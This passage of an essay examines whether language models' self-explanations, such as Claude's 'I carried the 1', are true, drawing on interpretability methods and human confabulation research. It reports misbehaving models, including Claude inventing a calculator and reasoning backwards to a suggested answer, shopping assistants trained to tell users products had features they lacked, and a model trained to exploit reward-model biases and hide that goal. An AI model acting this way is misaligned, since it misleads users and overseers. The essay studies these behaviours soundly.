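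In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved the much more general result that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complex the translation can be. They also demonstrated the problem on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". Untrained language models can't do this task, but with a powerful enough translation they matched an algorithm for it in 100% of interventions. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough.

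Allowing only linear translations, which use weighted sums of activations, avoids this result, but researchers could then miss a carry that a network represents non-linearly. Some limit is essential for self-descriptions, because with unlimited translations almost no claim about procedure could be false. Researchers should set the limit before they look for the carry.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest checking whether the description predicts behaviour in new cases. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by the natural procedure, they should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. Likewise, a good description of how Claude adds should predict its answers, including the wrong ones, to sums that researchers didn't use to find the translation.

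### What each method would get wrong

Correct answers alone can't show which method a model uses. Barman and colleagues illustrate this with an operation the philosopher Saul Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who had only ever added smaller numbers would have no past answer that showed they had been adding rather than "quadding". The two operations differ only on problems like 36 + 59, for which quus gives 5.

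Errors can be more informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists systematic errors among the evidence about a model's procedure. The following table illustrates what two methods would predict and is not a finding about Claude.

| Sum | Column addition with a forgotten carry | Correct last digit with an estimate off by ten |
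|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 85 | 85 or 105 |
| 32 + 51 = 83 | 83, because there is no carry to forget | 73 or 93 |

A single answer of 85 would fit both methods. An answer of 105 would count against a forgotten carry, but it might be rare even if the model used an estimate. An estimate of 92 would have to fall by only a little over 2 to make 85 the nearest number ending in 5, but rise by more than 8 to make it 105. Sums without a carry are therefore a better test. Errors of ten in both directions on such sums would point to an estimate, although column addition could also produce answers ten too high if the model sometimes carried when it shouldn't.

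Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all sums of two numbers below 100 right, so there are no natural errors to examine. Researchers could add random noise to the size features and count the wrong answers. Longer sums would produce errors without any intervention, but the model might use a different method for them.

Studies of other models show that real errors are hard to interpret. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that a large proportion of models' addition mistakes fit one of two patterns. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers' digits. In the other, called a close carry failure, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when one adds up to 10.

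When a model gets a carry wrong in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, the error looks like a mistake in column addition, but an approximate method could produce it too. Suppose the model used a rough estimate of the sum to choose the tens digit and found the last digit separately. For 34 + 56 = 90, an estimate just below 90 would give 80, the same answer as a missed carry. If the model just tended to forget carries, it should miss them as often in columns that add up to 15 as in those that add up to 10. A concentration of errors at 9 and 10 therefore fits an estimate at least as well as it fits column addition.

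The number of carries is not a reliable guide either. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all of small transformers' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, including two in a row. But nearly all random sums of that length do too, so the pattern means little unless the test included plenty of sums with fewer carries. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relationship between carries and accuracy in a language model. This doesn't rule out carrying, since a model that carries reliably wouldn't make more mistakes on sums with more carries.

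The same study did find that, on one type of problem, the model always got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. The first three digits formed a single token, so the error depended on how the model divided up the number. The study interprets this pattern as a sign of some underlying algorithm, but the schoolbook method doesn't predict it.

### More than one explanation of the same network

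The mechanistic account, like Claude's, could be wrong, or it could be one of several that fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests make a mechanistic explanation identifiable.

Researchers trained tiny networks on logic problems so that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both algorithms passed the intervention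 tests perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had only one interpretation, and preferring the simplest interpretation didn't single one out.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over. Training a network on up to four logic problems at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model learns far more tasks, but it is also far larger, so it isn't clear whether it would have more explanations or fewer. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

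Only some of this ambiguity matters for self-descriptions. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A model that says "I carried the 1" makes no claim about where the carrying took place, so only disagreements about the algorithm affect whether the statement is true. Even explanations that describe different algorithms may agree on whether the model carried. For example, Claude might add with lookup features or by combining angles on a helix, but neither account includes a carry.

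Part of the disagreement also comes from describing a network at different levels of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on this level. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfectly accurate interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Using the same level for every interpretation removes this source of disagreement, but not the disagreement Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations of the same kind.

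### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many small areas that some appeared to respond by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

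*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects cases in which probes, feature-finding methods and even causal tests produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which contain no learned mechanism to explain.

The paper proposes comparing every result with the same analysis of random networks. The probability of doing this well by chance is then estimated as

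p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

Twenty random networks are enough to bring p just below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

In one example, researchers used probes to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the result at any layer from those of 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still preserves some information about its input, so the same problem would apply to a probe for a carry.

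This criticism weakens some of the evidence about Claude more than the rest. Plausible feature labels are not enough evidence on their own, since similar methods have found seemingly meaningful features in random transformers. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped one lookup feature for another, which changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. That result is much harder to dismiss, because a random network has no correct year to shift by the right amount. Sutter and colleagues' objection also has less force here, because the features came from a network trained to imitate Claude on ordinary text, not from a mapping fitted to produce the expected answer.

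A network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination. Showing with a good intervention that one pathway is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the only one. The remedy is to use more varied interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results.

The paper doesn't dispute the objection that Claude must follow one particular algorithm, even if researchers can't prove which one. But it points out that identifying that algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Until researchers have that, they should report all the explanations that fit the existing evidence.

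### A standard for judging self-descriptions

Before judging a self-description, researchers should establish that it is meant as a report of what happened, not a justification. They should also state the level at which they are judging it and how complex a translation they will allow. They can then compare it with every explanation that has passed the tests, not only the one they prefer.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Example |
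|---|---|---|
| True at a stated level | Interventions on the steps it names have the predicted effects, the same analysis fails on random networks, and the description predicts new cases | A small arithmetic network carries, at the level of procedure |
| False | Every explanation that fits the evidence conflicts with it, and the tests would probably have detected the step if it had occurred | Gemini read its poem aloud several times |
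| Unsupported | Some explanations that fit the evidence include the step and others don't, or the tests could easily have missed it | Olmo-3-7B carries internally when it adds |

The small network can't describe itself, so its example shows only what the evidence for a true description would look like.

By this standard, "I added 36 and 59" is a true description of what Claude computes. As a claim about procedure, "I carried the 1" is unsupported and probably false. Before calling it false without qualification, researchers would still need to try the swap to a pair of digits that doesn't carry. If the answer stayed in the nineties, any carry in the model would have no effect on the tens digit, so it would not be a carry in the schoolbook sense.

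## Confabulation, honest error, indifference to truth or deception

If researchers ran the missing test and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement "I carried the 1" is false, they would still have to explain why Claude wrote it. A person who gives a false account of how they reached an answer may be mistaken, may have made the account up without noticing, may not care whether it is true, or may be lying. Writers on language models have used all four explanations, and each requires different evidence.

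### What each diagnosis requires

A pupil might tell a teacher that they got 95 by carrying the 1, when they did not. If they used column addition on the previous problem and have mixed the two up, they have made an honest error. If 95 came to mind and they sincerely describe the usual method, they are confabulating. If they say whatever will satisfy the teacher, they are indifferent to the truth. If they copied the answer from a neighbour and want to hide it, they are deceiving the teacher.

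| Diagnosis | Belief about the mechanism | Access to the truth | Concern for the truth | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | False, because the evidence was misleading or misread | Incomplete | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | False, and formed while making up the account | None, which the speaker doesn't notice | Yes | No |
| Indifference | None needed | Possible, but it makes no difference | No | Not about the mechanism |
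| Deception | True, but different from what the speaker says | Yes | Only as something to hide | Yes |

These definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, which language models may not have. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Machine Bullshit* by examining how a model internally represents reality (its "effective belief") and which outcomes it prioritises (its "effective intent").

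The same approach works for self-descriptions. A model has something like a belief about its mechanism if some internal state carries information about that mechanism. It has access to the truth if that state can influence its reply. The truth matters to the reply if changing the state changes what the model writes. Intent is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be that the model gives a false account when the truth would disadvantage it and a true account otherwise.

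### The human studies behind "confabulation"

Split-brain patients provide striking examples of human confabulation. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to only the left half of one patient's brain and a snow scene to only the right half. The patient pointed to a matching picture with each hand, choosing a chicken and a shovel. The left half, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow. When asked about the shovel, the patient said you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

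Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people may also have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known example, researchers posing as market surveyors asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the pair on the far right, according to the psychology blog post *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare report that nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

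The stocking study shows that position affected choices overall, but not which shoppers it affected. One shopper might have picked the right-hand pair because it felt smoother to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual conclusion that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, arguing that this conclusion misidentifies what people could introspect. A shopper may correctly report a thought about the fabric and be wrong only about whether that thought caused the choice.

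Choice blindness experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know what each person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then on some trials covertly presented the rejected face as their choice. The photographs showed women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. Many participants didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. According to the BPS Research Digest, these reasons were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real choices. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had not simply been too polite to mention the switch.

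The effect also occurs with choices that are easier to tell apart than the faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before asking them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

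### What carries over to models

Claude's account of its addition resembles these explanations. It is fluent and plausible, but it leaves out what seems to have produced the answer. It may also come from a similar source. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* calls people's faulty guesses about their own thinking "causal theories". If people explain themselves with theories that everyone shares, an onlooker who knows only the situation should give much the same reasons. Blandfort and Pawar found something like this in models. A model's predictions about itself matched its behaviour no better than other models' predictions about themselves did. Relying on common theories therefore doesn't distinguish models from people.

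The theories may work less well for models, though, because people developed them by observing others with similar brains, and a model applies them to a network that may work differently.

The split-brain comparison also has a weakness. The speaking half of the patient's brain had no normal route to the picture of snow, whereas a transformer's attention can reach activations from earlier in the conversation. A severed connection like the patient's therefore doesn't explain why Claude fails to describe how it does addition.

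People who confabulate are also unaware that anything is wrong, which may not be true of Claude. In choice blindness experiments, for example, people defend a jam they didn't choose because they haven't noticed that it was swapped. When Claude similarly argued for an option it had previously rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its activations. This could be a sign that the network had registered the conflict, in which case "confabulation" would be the wrong word.

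It is also unclear whether Claude has anything like a sincere belief that it carried the 1. Researchers could test for this belief by checking whether the claim affects Claude's other answers. For example, they could ask which sums it would get wrong if it stopped carrying, or whether it would find 32 + 51 easier because that sum needs no carrying. Consistent answers would still be weak evidence, because Claude could work them out from its general knowledge of column addition.

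### Whether an explanation is just another output

A more radical view is that these diagnoses all assume too much, because a model's explanation has no special connection to the answer it is about. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model predicts one token after another, just as it did to produce the output. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data behind the original output, so a model that can't draw on these can't explain the mechanism. The argument also applies when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt, since the model still produces both in the same way.

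Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" implies more reflection than takes place. In one of Sarkar's examples, lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it said yes. That answer was no more reliable than the original citation, but it made the citation more convincing.

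The argument is valid, but its premise is too strong. When a model writes an explanation, attention at each layer can read what earlier positions held at that layer. So a feature that became active in the middle of the network while Claude was computing 95 is available to later layers when Claude writes about carrying. Results from the last few layers are harder to use, because few layers remain to process them. Claude's two pathways join near the end, but the features for the estimate and the last digit become active earlier.

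Experiments show that reports can depend on earlier activations. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations made it report the wrong language, even though the text was unchanged. Sarkar's conclusion that language models cannot explain themselves is therefore too broad. But that experiment concerned what Claude represented, not how it computed something. No one has shown that Claude's explanation of how it does addition uses the earlier activations.

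An explanation's reliability depends on whether the process it describes influences it, which is Šekrst's causation condition. Being a new output doesn't alone make an explanation unreliable, since a person's explanation also comes from later brain activity.

Researchers could test Sarkar's argument on addition by having Claude give the answer 95 once by adding and once by copying it from a note in the prompt. They would then transfer the activations behind the copied 95 into the conversation where Claude had added, leaving the text unchanged, and ask Claude how it got the answer. If Claude still described column addition, Sarkar's argument would hold for this explanation. If Claude said it had copied the answer, the explanation would depend on more than the visible text.

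Sarkar doesn't think such explanations are worthless. People's everyday explanations rarely describe neural mechanisms either, and are still useful. Sarkar recommends that chatbots say they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against their answer.

### The case for indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to say something else, a bullshitter can ignore it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshitters may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but do try to deceive people about what they are up to.

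University of Glasgow researchers applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, they argued that chatbots are indifferent to truth because they merely predict the next word. Liang and colleagues explain that the researchers distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's motives. The soft version is easier to apply to a model because it doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions.

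*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to the training process instead of to the model's mind. It argues that when people's preferences determine the reward, the model learns to satisfy them and truth "carries no gradient", meaning that making a reply more accurate doesn't in itself increase the reward. This is overstated for replies in general, since people often prefer correct answers and some training uses answers that a computer can check. It is much closer to the truth for explanations of a model's computation, which raters can't check against the network.

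Lindsey and colleagues use "bullshitting" more narrowly, for Claude's claim to have used a calculator to find a cosine. The word fits this case better than the addition case, because Claude doesn't need to inspect its circuits to know that it has no calculator. Researchers could ask Claude in the same setting whether it has one. If it said no, then it ignored information it could have used when it made the earlier claim. If it insisted that it did, honest error would be a better diagnosis.

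### Measuring indifference

Liang and colleagues propose a way to measure indifference across many statements. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability it gives to a statement being true as its belief. They then compare these beliefs with what the model tells a user:

bullshit index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. A model with false beliefs can still score near 0 if its claims match them, so the index separates honest error from indifference. A correlation near −1 between claims and beliefs would mean the model's claims systematically contradict its beliefs, which Liang and colleagues interpret as lying.

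They tested the idea with an AI shopping assistant. The assistant received information about whether a product had a feature that the user wanted, or was left without it. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows:

| What the assistant knew | Told the user that the product had the feature, before training | After training |
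|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 with training. Liang and colleagues found that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

The result shows that rewards can separate what a model says from what it would answer when questioned another way. It is less clear that the change is indifference to truth. A salesperson who knows which products have a feature, but tells every customer that theirs does, lies whenever the product lacks it. Because the claims hardly vary, they are almost unrelated to the salesperson's beliefs, and the index is high. Some of the 67.9% could be lies of this kind. The model's "beliefs" are also outputs, taken from its answers to multiple-choice questions and not from an examination of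 its mechanism.

This makes the index hard to use for "I carried the 1". Researchers would first need to measure what Claude represents about its own method. If they asked it again, it might repeat the same human theory of addition. The claim and the supposed belief would then agree, and a made-up account would look like an honest one.

### Objections to calling it bullshit

Times Higher Education's article objects that Frankfurt's project was moral, and that the Glasgow argument is mistaken about both the philosophy and the technology. Frankfurt was criticising people who ought to care about the truth. If a program can't care about anything, its lack of concern isn't the same kind of failing, just as nobody calls a rock a bullshitter for not caring about truth. Defenders of the term can reply that, unlike a rock, a chatbot answers factual questions and its developers designed it to sound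 convincing.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's predictions sometimes depend on whether it has the relevant information, so the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't show that it is indifferent to truth. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of any such sports figure. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default when Claude acts as an assistant, and familiar names suppress them. These features were weaker or inactive for the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

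The same mechanism can produce something like an honest error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude eventually declined to answer. Its original reply seems to have depended on a sign that it knew the answer, but the sign was misleading because Claude was familiar with the name and not the papers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that they had to change the features by large amounts, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

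Nobody has found a similar check for questions about how Claude computed something. If one exists, it may let Claude answer because addition is a familiar topic, as the known check did for Karpathy. It might not distinguish knowing how to add from knowing how Claude added. On this hypothesis, "I carried the 1" would be closer to an honest error than to bullshit. Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the "can't answer" and "known answer" features are active when Claude begins its explanation, and whether suppressing the "known answer" features makes Claude say that it doesn't know.

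### A model with something to hide

A self-description is deceptive only if the model represents the true mechanism and describes a different one. It isn't enough for the mechanism to be active. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 helps Claude add, but that doesn't mean Claude represents that it uses a lookup. Similarly, a person's visual system estimates distance without the person having any belief about how.

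An experimental model comes much closer to meeting this condition. Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. It learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional study. The researchers then rewarded it for catering to some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it concealed its motives when asked about them.

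Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the biases described in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one case when they presented the same questions and statements without the conversation format. The concept had become part of how the model acted as an assistant, even when the topic was unrelated to reward models.

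Features related to the biases also affected the model's behaviour. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model had never been directly trained to write such verses, but it added one about 85% of the time. In the example the researchers traced, suppressing the features cut the probability of this ending from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model listed top law schools and then changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples, it told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. Suppressing the features cut these figures to 6% and 0%.

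In the chocolate example, the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, and suppressing the bias features changed its answer to vegetables. But most of the support for "chocolate" came from other pathways, apparently because training had built in a direct habit of recommending it. If the model had explained the recommendation as a habit, it would have been partly right. An explanation that leaves out a model's hidden goal can therefore be more misleading about some answers than others.

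The evidence of concealment is much stronger for the hidden-goal model than for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. The hidden-goal model had been trained on a description of what it was hiding, the relevant features influenced its replies, and training had penalised it for disclosing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was probably not trained on any description of how it adds, and there is no known reason why training would have discouraged it from mentioning an estimate.

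The evidence still doesn't show that the model intends to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues traced the biased replies, not the replies in which the model concealed its motives. The penalty could have taught the model to avoid certain words without representing what the listener would come to believe. Researchers could trace an evasive reply and check whether the bias features contribute to the evasion. They could also tell the model that the user already knows about the biases. A model that was concealing them to mislead the user would then have less reason to do so, so continued evasion would suggest that it had only learned to avoid the topic.

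### Which diagnosis fits which case

Some cases don't fit clearly into one of these categories. When Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to make up the value of a cosine, Lindsey and colleagues called it motivated reasoning, and elsewhere wrote that Claude worked backwards to "confabulate" the value. The graph shows that the suggested answer shaped the step, but not whether Claude represented the fact that it was working backwards, so it isn't enough evidence to call the step deceptive. Calling it confabulation assumes that Claude had no access to what it was doing, which the graph doesn't show either.

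In another model, the same sentence, "I carried the 1", could be deceptive. The evidence for deception would be good if developers had penalised the model for mentioning estimates and it described its two pathways accurately only when it expected no penalty.

| Case | Best diagnosis so far | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude says it carried the 1 | Confabulation, if the word doesn't require a sincere belief | Evidence that it represents its real method and can report it would point to indifference or deception |
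| Claude says it used a calculator | Indifference | A consistent belief that it has a calculator would point to honest error |
| Claude works backwards from a suggested answer | Undecided | A representation of working backwards, hidden only from users who would object, would point to deception |
| A model leaves out a hint that changed its answer | Undecided | Mentioning the hint whenever someone asks about it directly would suggest an incomplete account rather than concealment |
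| A model says that it never plans ahead | Honest error, learned from texts about language models | Switching to whichever view the user prefers would point to indifference |
| A model with a trained hidden goal keeps it secret | Concealment, probably deceptive | Finding that the goal plays no part in the evasive reply would point to a learned habit |
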